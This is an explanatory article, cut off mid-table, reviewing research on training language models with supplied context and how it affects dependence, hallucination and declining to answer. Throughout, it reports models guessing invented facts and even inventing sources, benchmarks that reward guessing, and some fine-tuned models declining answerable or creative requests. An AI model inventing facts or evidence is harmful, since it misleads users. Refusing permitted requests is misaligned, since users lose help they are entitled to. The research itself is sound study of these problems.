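# Does training with supplied context make language models dependent on it, or more honest without it?

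## What training with context means and what it could teach

A large language model can draw on supplied context and stored knowledge to answer a question. Supplied context is material that a user or a piece of software puts in the model's input alongside the question, such as a document, a page of search results or an image. Stored knowledge (most papers say parametric knowledge) is whatever the model can recall without that context. It comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that retain part of what the training text contained.

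Developers often train models on examples that include supplied context so that the models learn to use it well. A model trained this way may only get better at following evidence, or it may also come to depend on that evidence and do badly when a search fails or a user forgets to attach a file. When the evidence is missing, the model may either acknowledge that it lacks the information or make something up.

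### How facts get into a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write the loss, which training tries to minimize, as the average of −log p(x) over training texts x, where p(x) is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in x. The loss on a token is close to zero if the model gave that token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Training shifts the weights to reduce the loss.

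This works well for spelling and grammar, where every example helps with the next, but birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting with facts of this kind, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contained no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew.

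The same property makes birth dates useful for experiments on memory. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented biographies with a birthdate and five other attributes per person, none of which can be inferred from the others, so a correct answer has to come from recall. The example here is also invented. Edda Varnholt is an obscure botanist, born in 1887, whom the pretraining text mentions at most once.

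Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining on a much smaller set of examples, usually pairs of a prompt and a target answer. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

In retrieval, a search system picks out documents that look relevant to the question, and software pastes them into the model's input. This involves no training, so the model's weights don't change. But developers can also put retrieved documents into fine-tuning examples, and then the documents affect how training changes the weights.

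### The same answer under two losses

Take the question "In what year was Edda Varnholt born?" with the target answer "1887". A developer can fine-tune on that pair alone, or add a short biographical note that contains the year. The loss without the note is

−log p(answer | question)

and with it

−log p(answer | question, context).

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, write the same two formulas as sums over the tokens of the answer. The note can go in the prompt next to the question or, as in their main experiments, directly before the answer sentence it supports. Either way, the loss usually covers only the answer tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the note.

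Lee and colleagues tested that last choice by also training a version in which the loss covered the document's tokens. With documents present at test time, this version averaged 55.9 points over eleven datasets, against 61.5 for the version with loss on the answer alone. Without the documents, the answer-only version did the same as the other or worse. They hypothesize that a model can only get good at predicting a document's words by storing some of its content. So Varnholt's biography teaches a model quite different things as pretraining text than as context for a fine-tuning example, even though the words are identical.

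Some made-up numbers show how large the difference could be. If the year is a single token and the model, without the note, gives a hundred birth years about equal probability, then 1887 gets 1% and the loss is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). With the note in view, a pretrained model that can already copy might give 1887 a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.99 without the note and 0.05 with it, so the push is about twenty times as strong without the note.

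What that push teaches is less clear. The model could store the fact, by raising the probability of 1887 for Varnholt in particular. But there is a cheaper improvement. Suppose the model started out with 60% on "I don't know" and the other 40% spread over the hundred years. Then 1887 had a probability of 0.4% and the loss was 5.5. Moving everything onto the years brings the loss down to 4.6, and the model has learned nothing about Varnholt. It has learned that questions like this one get a year. (There is evidence that this happens: Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning on new information can at first lower and later raise the rate of made-up answers.)

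When the note is in the input, the model can produce the year almost entirely by copying from the note, so storing the year or learning to pick a plausible one would help little. The model still learns the form of the answer, because the target in both versions is a year with no hedge.

### Two predictions

One might first expect training with context to make a model dependent on it. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, argue that when the relevant information is in the training context, a model can lower its loss by using it there, so there is less pressure to encode it in the weights. The model learns to "contextualize" the information rather than "internalize" it, in their terms. A model with what they call context addiction does well with useful context but deteriorates when the context is missing or misleading.

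Uzunoglu and colleagues support this with a small theorem. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about the task that the weights must hold for a model with context length k to keep its expected error at or below ρ. Then I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ) whenever m is longer than k, because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra part and behave like the model with the shorter one, so it never needs more information in its weights. They point out that this shows longer context *can* reduce what the weights must store. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training finds such a solution.

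Training with documents has made a model dependent on them if, without them, it does worse than an otherwise identical model trained without documents. A drop in accuracy when the documents are removed isn't enough to show this, since almost any model does worse on factual questions without them. Suppose a model trained with documents answers 70% of questions correctly when it has them and 40% when it doesn't. If the model trained without documents gets 48% on the same no-context test, the 8-point difference is a sign of dependence. The first model may have failed to store new facts from the fine-tuning data, such as Varnholt's birth year, or it may have become worse at recalling old ones from pretraining, such as Darwin's. Worse recall of old facts would be more worrying for anyone who deploys the model, because nobody fine-tunes an assistant on every fact it will need.

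The other prediction is that training with context makes models more honest. If every specific detail in the target answers has a source in the input, training never rewards the model for giving details without a source, so it doesn't teach the model to invent them. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Lee and colleagues, expresses the hope that training with context will make the model rely less on stored knowledge and ground its answers in the documents, and so hallucinate less.

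This argument has two weak points. First, pretraining has already produced a model that fills in plausible dates, as the three wrong birthdays illustrate, and a fine-tuning set that doesn't add to the habit doesn't necessarily remove it. Second, not teaching a model to invent answers doesn't teach it to say that it doesn't know or that the evidence is missing. If every training example has a document, the loss contains no term for a question without one. The 2025 version notes only that without context the model generates its response from the query alone. That response could be "I don't know", "1902" or, worse, "According to the biographical note, 1902", which makes up the evidence as well as the date.

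Both predictions could be true, though people tend to treat them as opposed. Dependence concerns how many questions the model gets right without context, while honesty concerns whether it admits that it doesn't know the other answers or makes them up. After training with context, for example, a model could recall fewer birth years and also invent fewer.

### Reading the experiments as a grid

Studies in this area differ in the context they supply during training and testing, and many apparent disagreements result from these differences. The training context can be absent, relevant, irrelevant, or mixed across examples. The test context can be supporting (the note with 1887 in it), insufficient (an article on Varnholt's plant collection that has no dates), conflicting (a note with the wrong year, such as 1901), or absent, in which case the model gets only the question. Each cell below describes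 what we can learn from a result there.

| Context in training | Supporting in test | Insufficient in test | Conflicting in test | None in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Reading skill left over from pretraining | Guessing next to an unhelpful document | Pull of stored knowledge against the document | Baseline for dependence |
| **Relevant** | Gain from practice with documents | Copying of some other date | Copying of the false year | Dependence and honesty, the case both predictions are about |
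| **Irrelevant** | Cost of having learned to skip documents | Performance on inputs like those in training | Resistance to the false year | Control for input length and format |
| **Mixed** | How much of the gain survives | Declining, if some training answers were declines | Balance between document and memory | Whether practice without documents prevents dependence |

Models respond differently to irrelevant context than to no context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites 2024 tests by Cheng and colleagues in which, in over 60% of cases, an unrelated passage before a question made six models disregard an answer they had learned. A model that fails on the Varnholt question next to a passage on medieval poetry may therefore still have the year in its weights.

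The distinction also applies to training. In the fine-tuning experiments of Uzunoglu and colleagues, every example has eight documents, of which zero, four or eight come from the question's subject area. Keeping the number of documents fixed is a sensible control, but it means that the model at the low end of the range is trained with irrelevant documents. Lee and colleagues trained their comparison model with no documents.

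Conflicting context also makes it unclear which answer to count as correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a distinction between factuality errors, which contradict the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied context or instructions. A model that reads the false note and answers 1901 is faithful to the note but factually wrong. Uzunoglu and colleagues score against the true answer, so they count this as a failure. On the counterfactual benchmark that Lee and colleagues use, the expected answer is the one in the document, so the same behavior counts as a success. The same change in a model can therefore raise its score in one paper and lower it in the other.

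### Why accuracy can't measure honesty

Suppose three models are tested without context on 100 questions about obscure birth years, and each has learned 40 of the answers. The first model gets those 40 right and gives a plausible but wrong year for the other 60. The second also gets the 40 right but declines to answer the rest. The third declines the same 60 questions, along with 20 of the 40 whose answers it has learned.

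| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guesses when unsure** | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | −20 |
| **Declines when unsure** | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | +40 |
| **Declines too often** | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% | +20 |

The model that guesses and the model that declines when unsure have the same accuracy, although a user would have good reason to treat them very differently. Counting wrong answers separates those two, but it gives the same score to the model that declines too often and the one that declines only when it should. To detect the 20 false declines of the model that declines too often, the tester has to find out what it could have answered, for instance by asking again with an instruction to give a best guess. Honesty without context means answering what the model knows and declining the rest, so a test of it has to count correct answers, wrong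 answers and false declines.

Scoring by accuracy also gives developers a reason to prefer the model that guesses. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. If each error loses one point, the same guess averages −0.98 points. Kalai and colleagues show that with a penalty of L points per error, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one and 75% for a penalty of three.

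Real models come close to the made-up ones. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was two points more accurate. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so its lower score seems to have come from declining to answer rather than from being less able to answer.

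Some current benchmarks report accuracy and hallucination separately. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Of the made-up models, the guesser has a rate of 100% and the other two have a rate of zero. Among real models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by only 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a very accurate model can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers overall.

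Much of the research on training with context predates this kind of reporting or doesn't use it. Lee and colleagues check whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the response on most of their datasets, and Uzunoglu and colleagues check for an exact match on multiple-choice questions. Neither score gives credit for declining. If training with documents takes a model from 40 correct answers to 30 in a no-context test, the score falls by ten whether the model now declines those ten questions or makes up answers to them.

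## Fine-tuning on answers whose facts the model does not have

Without the biographical note, answering "1887" to the question about Edda Varnholt requires a fact that is in neither the input nor the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains many examples like this, because the people who write the answers know or look up facts that the weights don't contain.

### Why imitation might teach guessing

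Leo Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that imitating a better-informed person teaches a model to guess. Behavior cloning means training a model to reproduce what a human demonstrator did, and fine-tuning on written answers is one case of it. A demonstrator who knows more than the model rarely needs to ask for information. The model learns to ask just as rarely, even though it needs to ask more often. Let h stand for the facts that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. To imitate the demonstrator's response x without seeing h, the model has to average over the values h could take:

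P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling a response from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then responding as if it had been observed. For Varnholt, the model picks a plausible year and states it as confidently as a biographer who had checked the records would.

Gao also considered putting all the missing information in the context. This would work in theory, but Gao thought it impractical because people leave so much unstated. Also, if a developer forgets to supply a fact, the model guesses it and gives no sign that it guessed.

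John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, a news site, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph's contents into answers. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to answer from the graph. But training it to name the Han Solo spin-off when the graph doesn't contain *Solo* teaches it to answer without having the fact. The people who write the examples usually can't tell whether the model has the fact.

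Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and clarified that it applies only to questions a model must answer from stored knowledge, not to tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text. Goldberg added that merely memorizing the unknown answer would be harmless, but developers want models to generalize, and from these examples models generalize the habit of answering questions when they don't know the answer.

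In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) ran a small test of this. They had LLaMA 7B answer trivia questions, kept its correct answers as fine-tuning targets and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They built a second set in the same way from the answers of the larger LLaMA 13B, which has learned more facts. After five passes through the data, a 7B model trained on its own set gave 426 wrong answers to 17,524 new questions, while one trained on the 13B set gave 1,134. But the 13B set contained fewer "I don't know" targets, and the model trained on it also gave more correct answers (7,475 against 6,614), so it may simply have learned to answer more often.

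Gao and Schulman both saw reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates, as a way to teach the model when to express uncertainty. But Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that when the reward depends only on the final answer, it also reinforces false statements in the reasoning behind that answer. Models became 7.23% less likely, on average, to decline to answer when later asked about those falsehoods.

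### Slow learning, then more errors

Readers of Goldberg's post asked why fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights, wouldn't just add the missing fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning does eventually teach a model new facts, but slowly, and that the model hallucinates more as it learns them.

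They first had to determine what their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

| Category | Which answers were correct | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
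| **HighlyKnown** | The top answer every time | 24% |
| **MaybeKnown** | The top answer some of the time | 23% |
| **WeaklyKnown** | Only some of the random samples | 17% |
| **Unknown** | None of the 170 | 36% |

Next they fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs, varying the share of Unknown facts while keeping the number of examples fixed. Neither the training nor the test inputs had any supplied context. Accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Up to this point the Unknown examples were close to neutral, since removing them from the training set hardly changed the results. The harm came later, as the model memorized them. A linear fit across all the runs gave

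accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

where K and U are the known and Unknown examples the model had learned, as fractions of the training set. The fit explains 86% of the variance, so the rise in errors is close to proportional to the number of new facts learned.

The harm also extended to types of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded an organization. Gekhman and colleagues take this to support the idea that the model had learned to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. Another of their results is harder to explain that way. When they trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training. A model that had only learned to guess when it doesn't know should still answer those questions correctly.

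These models answered every question, so the experiments measured accuracy and not willingness to decline. In one test, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown and changed the Unknown answers to "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 correct and 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 43 correct and 57 wrong for the model that always answered. The change lost seven correct answers and avoided 35 errors, which most users would probably accept.

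### Answers written with documents the student never sees

Answers written with the help of retrieved documents are more accurate, but they may also contain more facts that the model being trained on them doesn't know. Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this with biographies in *FLAME*. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people using retrieved documents, then fine-tuned the original model on the biographies without the documents. (Some developers deliberately do something similar, giving a teacher model context that the student never gets.) The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on 183 other people, without context, and scored its biographies with FActScore, the percentage of individual facts in a text that a reference source supports.

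| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| **Base model with retrieval** | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| **Fine-tuned on its own biographies** | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| **Fine-tuned on retrieval-backed biographies** | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| **Preference training toward retrieval-backed biographies** | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

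Fine-tuning on better answers produced a slightly worse model. Lin and colleagues call it "significantly less factual", but the gap between the two fine-tuned versions is only 2.2 points, or about two more wrong facts per biography, which is weak evidence on its own.

Preference training had a much larger effect. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The preferred biographies were written with retrieval and the rejected ones without it. The trained model stated almost 35 wrong facts per biography. It also stated more facts in total, so part of the added errors may come from learning to write in more detail than it could support.

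The method the paper is named after replaces human-written answers to factual instructions with the model's own answers. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced Llama-2 70B's wrong facts per biography from 26.8 to 19.5 and raised its FActScore from 44.7 to 49.5. The base model, prompted with five example biographies, still scored higher, at 53.1.

### Removing the unknown claims

A human-written answer usually mixes facts the model has with facts it lacks, so replacing the whole answer discards good material. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested individual claims instead. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a set of human-written conversations.

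A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, split each answer into claims, about 18 on average. It set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim it wrote five questions, and the base model answered each question twice, without context. A claim counted as known if at least two of its five questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting answer.

Suppose the claim is that Varnholt was born in 1887. The claim stays in if the base model answers 1887 to two differently worded questions and gives another year for no more than two of the five. Becker and colleagues require support from two questions because a single question can give the answer away. They allow some contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers.

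About 79% of the claims that needed stored knowledge passed. The stronger model then rewrote each answer without the failed claims. In 302 cases too little remained, so it replaced the answer with a statement declining to answer.

Comparing only with ordinary fine-tuning would not show whether the benefit came from removing unknown claims or from adding those 302 declines. So Becker and colleagues built training sets that all had the same prompts, the same 302 declines and 1,777 other answers. The sets were meant to differ only in the share of known claims among those that needed stored knowledge. The researchers tested the models without context on 500 people with Wikipedia pages and on a more varied set of 500 entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

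| Known claims in training | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: declined | Biographies: number of supported claims | Varied entities: claims supported | Varied entities: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 | 84.7% | 97 |
| **50%** | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 | 78.7% | 45 |
| **0%** | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 | 79.0% | 22 |

All three models saw the same declines in training. When the other answers contained only known facts, the model declined for 43% of the people, but when half the claims were unknown, it declined for under 3%. Plausibly, the declines can teach a model to hold back when it lacks the facts only if its other training answers don't keep stating facts it lacks. Half unknown claims did nearly as much harm as all unknown claims, so the effect looks more like a threshold than the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found for accuracy.

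The rise in supported claims is harder to interpret. The model trained only on known claims answered for 286 people, while the model trained on a set with half known claims answered for 487. The first model probably skipped the obscure people, so some of the improvement must come from leaving out hard cases. The answers in the three training sets also differed in length, averaging 16.5, 13.8 and 12.6 claims. The experiment used one base model.

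The evidence is better on what happens within the answers. Becker and colleagues also tested UNIT_cut, an earlier method by Wu and colleagues that removes claims from the training data if the model gives them a low probability. On biographies, a model with ordinary fine-tuning made 5,061 supported claims (36.0% of its total) and declined to answer four times. With UNIT_cut, it made 5,043 supported claims (45.1%) and declined three times. That implies about a third fewer false claims, with almost as many true ones. Removing unfamiliar claims from training can therefore reduce how much a model makes up, even if it still answers almost every question.

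Becker and colleagues' full method raised the share of supported claims further, to 56.2%, but it declined for 252 of the 500 people and roughly halved the number of supported claims, to 2,561. About 50 points of its 76.4 FActScore come from declines, which are counted as fully supported. The results also depended heavily on the number of declines in training. With 100 instead of 302, the model declined for 66 people and 43.9% of its claims were supported.

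Becker and colleagues also used a benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Their model declined 64% to 79% of the unanswerable questions across the benchmark's three parts, compared with 44% to 57% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the precision and recall they report imply that it also declined about twice as many answerable questions as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. In the worst part, declines on answerable questions rose from 24% to 47%. Some of these declines were justified, since a small model won't know the answer to every answerable question. But the model clearly made some mistakes in a test of instruction following, where it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

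FLAME did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in this comparison. On biographies, 34.0% of its claims were supported, compared with 36.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the varied entities, the figures were 73.0% and 76.6%. Becker and colleagues point out that a base model's own answers can contain fabrications, which FLAME then uses as training targets. This may be a bigger problem for a 4B model than for the 70B model in the original work.

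These methods all limit the training answers to facts the model already has. Prereq-Tune instead supplies the missing facts during training and removes them afterwards.

### Forgetting as a rival explanation

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the errors to forgetting. It argues that storing new facts damages the model's memory of old ones. The paper therefore uses "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

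In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known reliably before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop.

Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a frozen copy as the teacher, and then continue training on all the facts with the loss

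L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the usual loss on the target answers. L_distill measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, averaged over the training text, and λ sets its weight (1 in these experiments). The model can still learn that a particular place is in Greece, but the loss rises if its other predictions change. With this loss, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

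If the new facts aren't needed, a simpler option is to update only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the feed-forward layers. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions, although ordinary fine-tuning did less damage there. It ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy reached in any run, but only 2.6 points below its starting accuracy.

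To find the cause, they taught the model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had realistic names such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million places with realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning those with random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4 points.

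Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory in which each subject has a vector k and each answer a vector u. Learning that new subject j has answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece thus pushes Milan toward Greece too, because the model represents the two names similarly. Loc_fcfb46ee has much less in common with Milan, so Milan stays in Italy.

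### What would separate the two accounts

Kaplan and colleagues argue that learned guessing can't explain this difference, because the model knew nothing about either kind of place, so training on either should have taught it to guess. This is a good argument about the errors they measured, but they tested only facts the model had reliably known. A model that had learned to guess whenever it lacked an answer would still get those right, so they could easily have missed the habit.

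Forgetting doesn't easily explain why models trained on unknown claims declined to answer far less often in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, since a model that has lost facts has more reason to decline. Forgetting may well have added to their false claims, because the scores don't distinguish facts a model lost from facts it never had. Probably both things happen, with forgetting lowering accuracy on HighlyKnown facts and learned guessing making models decline less often. The "I don't know" experiment fits either account, because it removed both the new facts and the examples of answering without knowledge.

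The two accounts lead to different predictions about training with supplied context. If the main problem is forgetting, a note in the input should help because the model no longer has to store the new fact. The model should then recall more old facts when tested without context, though it would not necessarily decline to answer more often. If the main problem is learned guessing, the note should reduce made-up answers about things the model never knew.

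One could separate forgetting from learned guessing by training a model on the random-identifier facts and then asking it about obscure real people, with the option to decline. Since those facts cause little forgetting, any rise in made-up answers would point to learned guessing. No rise would be less informative, because the model might have learned to guess only about strange identifiers.

A better test might be to train only the attention layers on the half-unknown data of Becker and colleagues, with the 302 declines included. The model would then store few new facts and should forget little. If it still declined for only a dozen or so people, it must have learned to answer regardless of what it knows. If the number rose toward 200, storing the new facts would be the more likely cause. Self-distillation would be less useful here, because a penalty for moving away from the teacher could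 suppress both forgetting and a new habit of guessing.

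## Supplying the missing facts in training and then taking them away

Cutting unknown facts out of the training answers reduces made-up claims, but it also discards much usable text. A developer could instead keep the answers and supply the missing facts during training. The model would then have 1887 available when it trains on the question about Varnholt, and training would never reward it for a guess. If the argument for honesty is right, the model should make up less once the facts are removed. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) tried this with a method called Prereq-Tune in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*.

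### One adapter for facts and one for the task

Prereq-Tune relies on LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed, and can attach or remove afterwards. Let θ be the original weights. Liu and colleagues first train a knowledge adapter K on plain statements of the facts that the answers will need:

minimize over K: L(θ + K; statements)

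Then they freeze K and train a skill adapter S on the task itself, such as writing biographies:

minimize over S: L_task(θ + K + S; task examples)

Finally they remove K and test the model θ + S.

In the Varnholt case, K would learn "Edda Varnholt was born in 1887" from many rewordings of the sentence. By the time S trains on the question, the model already gives 1887 a high probability, so S has little left to learn except the form of the answer, as it would if a note in the prompt gave the date.

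S always has K beside it in training but never in use, and the loss above doesn't determine how S behaves alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### Five versions of the same invented people

For biographies, Liu and colleagues trained only on invented people. GPT-4 wrote the biographies, modeled on real Wikipedia pages, and the researchers threw out any whose subject shared a name with a Wikipedia entry. They split the rest into single statements and drew five random subsets of statements for each of 397 people. Each subset got its own knowledge adapters and a short biography that GPT-4 wrote from those statements alone.

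For Avery Linwood, one of the invented people, one version of the facts might contain only a birth year and another only a birthplace. The request is "Generate a biography for Avery Linwood" in both cases, but the target answer depends on which knowledge adapter is attached. S therefore can't succeed by memorizing one biography of Linwood or by filling in what biographies usually contain.

The people have to be invented, because the model might still have a real fact from pretraining even if the researchers left it out of an adapter.

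Besides supplying missing facts, this training gives the model practice in leaving out facts that its weights don't hold. The versions differ mostly in what they omit, so training on the one without a birth year rewards a biography that doesn't mention a birth year. Ordinary training with documents may not include any of this practice.

### Fewer wrong claims about real people

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and had it write biographies of 183 real people without using context or a knowledge adapter. Accuracy is again measured by FActScore, but this time vague claims are excluded, such as that someone continues to inspire new generations. Multiplying accuracy by the number of claims gives a rough count of the right claims per biography, and subtracting that from the total gives the wrong ones.

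| Training of Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | Claims per biography | Right (approx.) | Wrong (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary, real people** | 32.7% | 20.8 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| **Ordinary, popular real people only** | 41.2% | 15.4 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| **Ordinary, real people, GPT-4 paraphrases** | 34.8% | 19.7 | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| **Ordinary, invented people** | 15.4% | 20.6 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| **Prereq-Tune, invented people** | 45.3% | 16.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

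The Prereq-Tune model made about as many correct claims as the model with ordinary fine-tuning, and about five fewer wrong ones. Because shorter answers tend to be more accurate, Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the training biographies. Prereq-Tune did better at every length they tried. Very little of the gain came from imitating GPT-4's writing, as the row with GPT-4 paraphrases shows.

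A much simpler method achieves about two thirds of the gain. It uses ordinary fine-tuning, but only on examples about people whose Wikipedia pages get more than 1,000 views a month. But the same filter lowered accuracy on medical topics from 69.9% to 65.9%, while Prereq-Tune raised it to 74.4%. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Prereq-Tune beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 1.5 points (47.9% against 46.4%).

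The 15.4% is the most informative number in the table, because that model trained on the same invented biographies as the Prereq-Tune model but without the knowledge stage. It probably overstates the harm somewhat. Liu and colleagues reused the training settings they had chosen for Prereq-Tune, and the damage from unknown facts tends to come late in training, so a run that stopped earlier might have done better. But a gap of 30 points is hard to explain by settings alone. In the conference version of the paper, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) add that Prereq-Tune beats ordinary fine-tuning by more when the training facts are unfamiliar, as expected if unfamiliar facts do the harm.

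Forgetting could explain part of this. Removing K also removes any damage it does to the model's memory of real people. Names like Avery Linwood resemble real ones, and realistic names did by far the most damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Using LoRA isn't enough to prevent forgetting. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned with it, accuracy on old facts still ended between 78% and 84%, close to the 78% of ordinary fine-tuning. So if Prereq-Tune protects memory, it does so by removing K, the adapter that holds the facts.

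Judging by the counts of right and wrong claims, different explanations may matter in different comparisons. Ordinary training on invented people roughly halved the number of correct claims, which looks like lost memory or a habit of inventing whole careers. Prereq-Tune produced about as many correct claims as ordinary training on real people but over a third fewer wrong ones, which looks more like the model guessing less.

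### What happens when the facts are gone

Liu and colleagues tested whether the model answers from the attached adapter. They took the skill adapter from the short-question task and made two new knowledge adapters with conflicting facts about invented people who had not appeared in training. Mira Telka, for example, is an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. With either knowledge adapter attached, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time. With neither attached, it matched one version on 15.5% of questions and the other on 5.2%.

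They also tested the model on the invented facts from training. Without its knowledge adapter, it got 4.0% right. A model trained directly on those facts got 58.0%, and one that had never seen them got 3.9%. The skill adapter had therefore stored almost none of the facts it trained alongside. This supports the part of the dependence argument that says training won't put a fact into the weights if the model can get it elsewhere. In this case, the training did no visible harm to the model's recall of old facts, since accuracy on real questions rose slightly.

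After the drop from 95%, the remaining scores of 5% to 16% are closer to a sign of guessing than of honesty. Mira Telka doesn't exist, so without the adapter an honest model would decline every question about such people and score zero. Since the two versions conflict, an answer can match only one of them, so the model gave a specific, baseless answer to at least 20.7% of the questions, not counting any guesses that matched neither version. A model with ordinary fine-tuning on real questions matched the two versions 14.9% and 5.2% of the time, so there is no sign here that Prereq-Tune reduced guessing on short questions.

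This isn't quite a fair test of the idea, however. For short questions, Liu and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

L_task(θ + K + S; all questions) + α · L_task(θ + S; real questions)

The extra term trains S on real questions without K, so that S learns to work without it. But some of those questions are about facts the model lacks, so the term could have brought back the guessing that the method was meant to avoid. The biography model was trained without this term, but its test scored the claims it made and didn't count how often it declined to answer.

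### Declining still had to be taught

Liu and colleagues measured whether the model declined to answer in an extension of the method. For each invented fact, they made a version in which no knowledge adapter had learned it and the target answer was "I don't know". They compared the result with an existing method that teaches the same reply using real questions the model can't answer.

| Test without context | Existing method | Prereq-Tune with declines |
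|---|---|---|
| **Known questions: correct** | 53.20% | 54.94% |
| **Known questions: false declines** | 35.51% | 33.64% |
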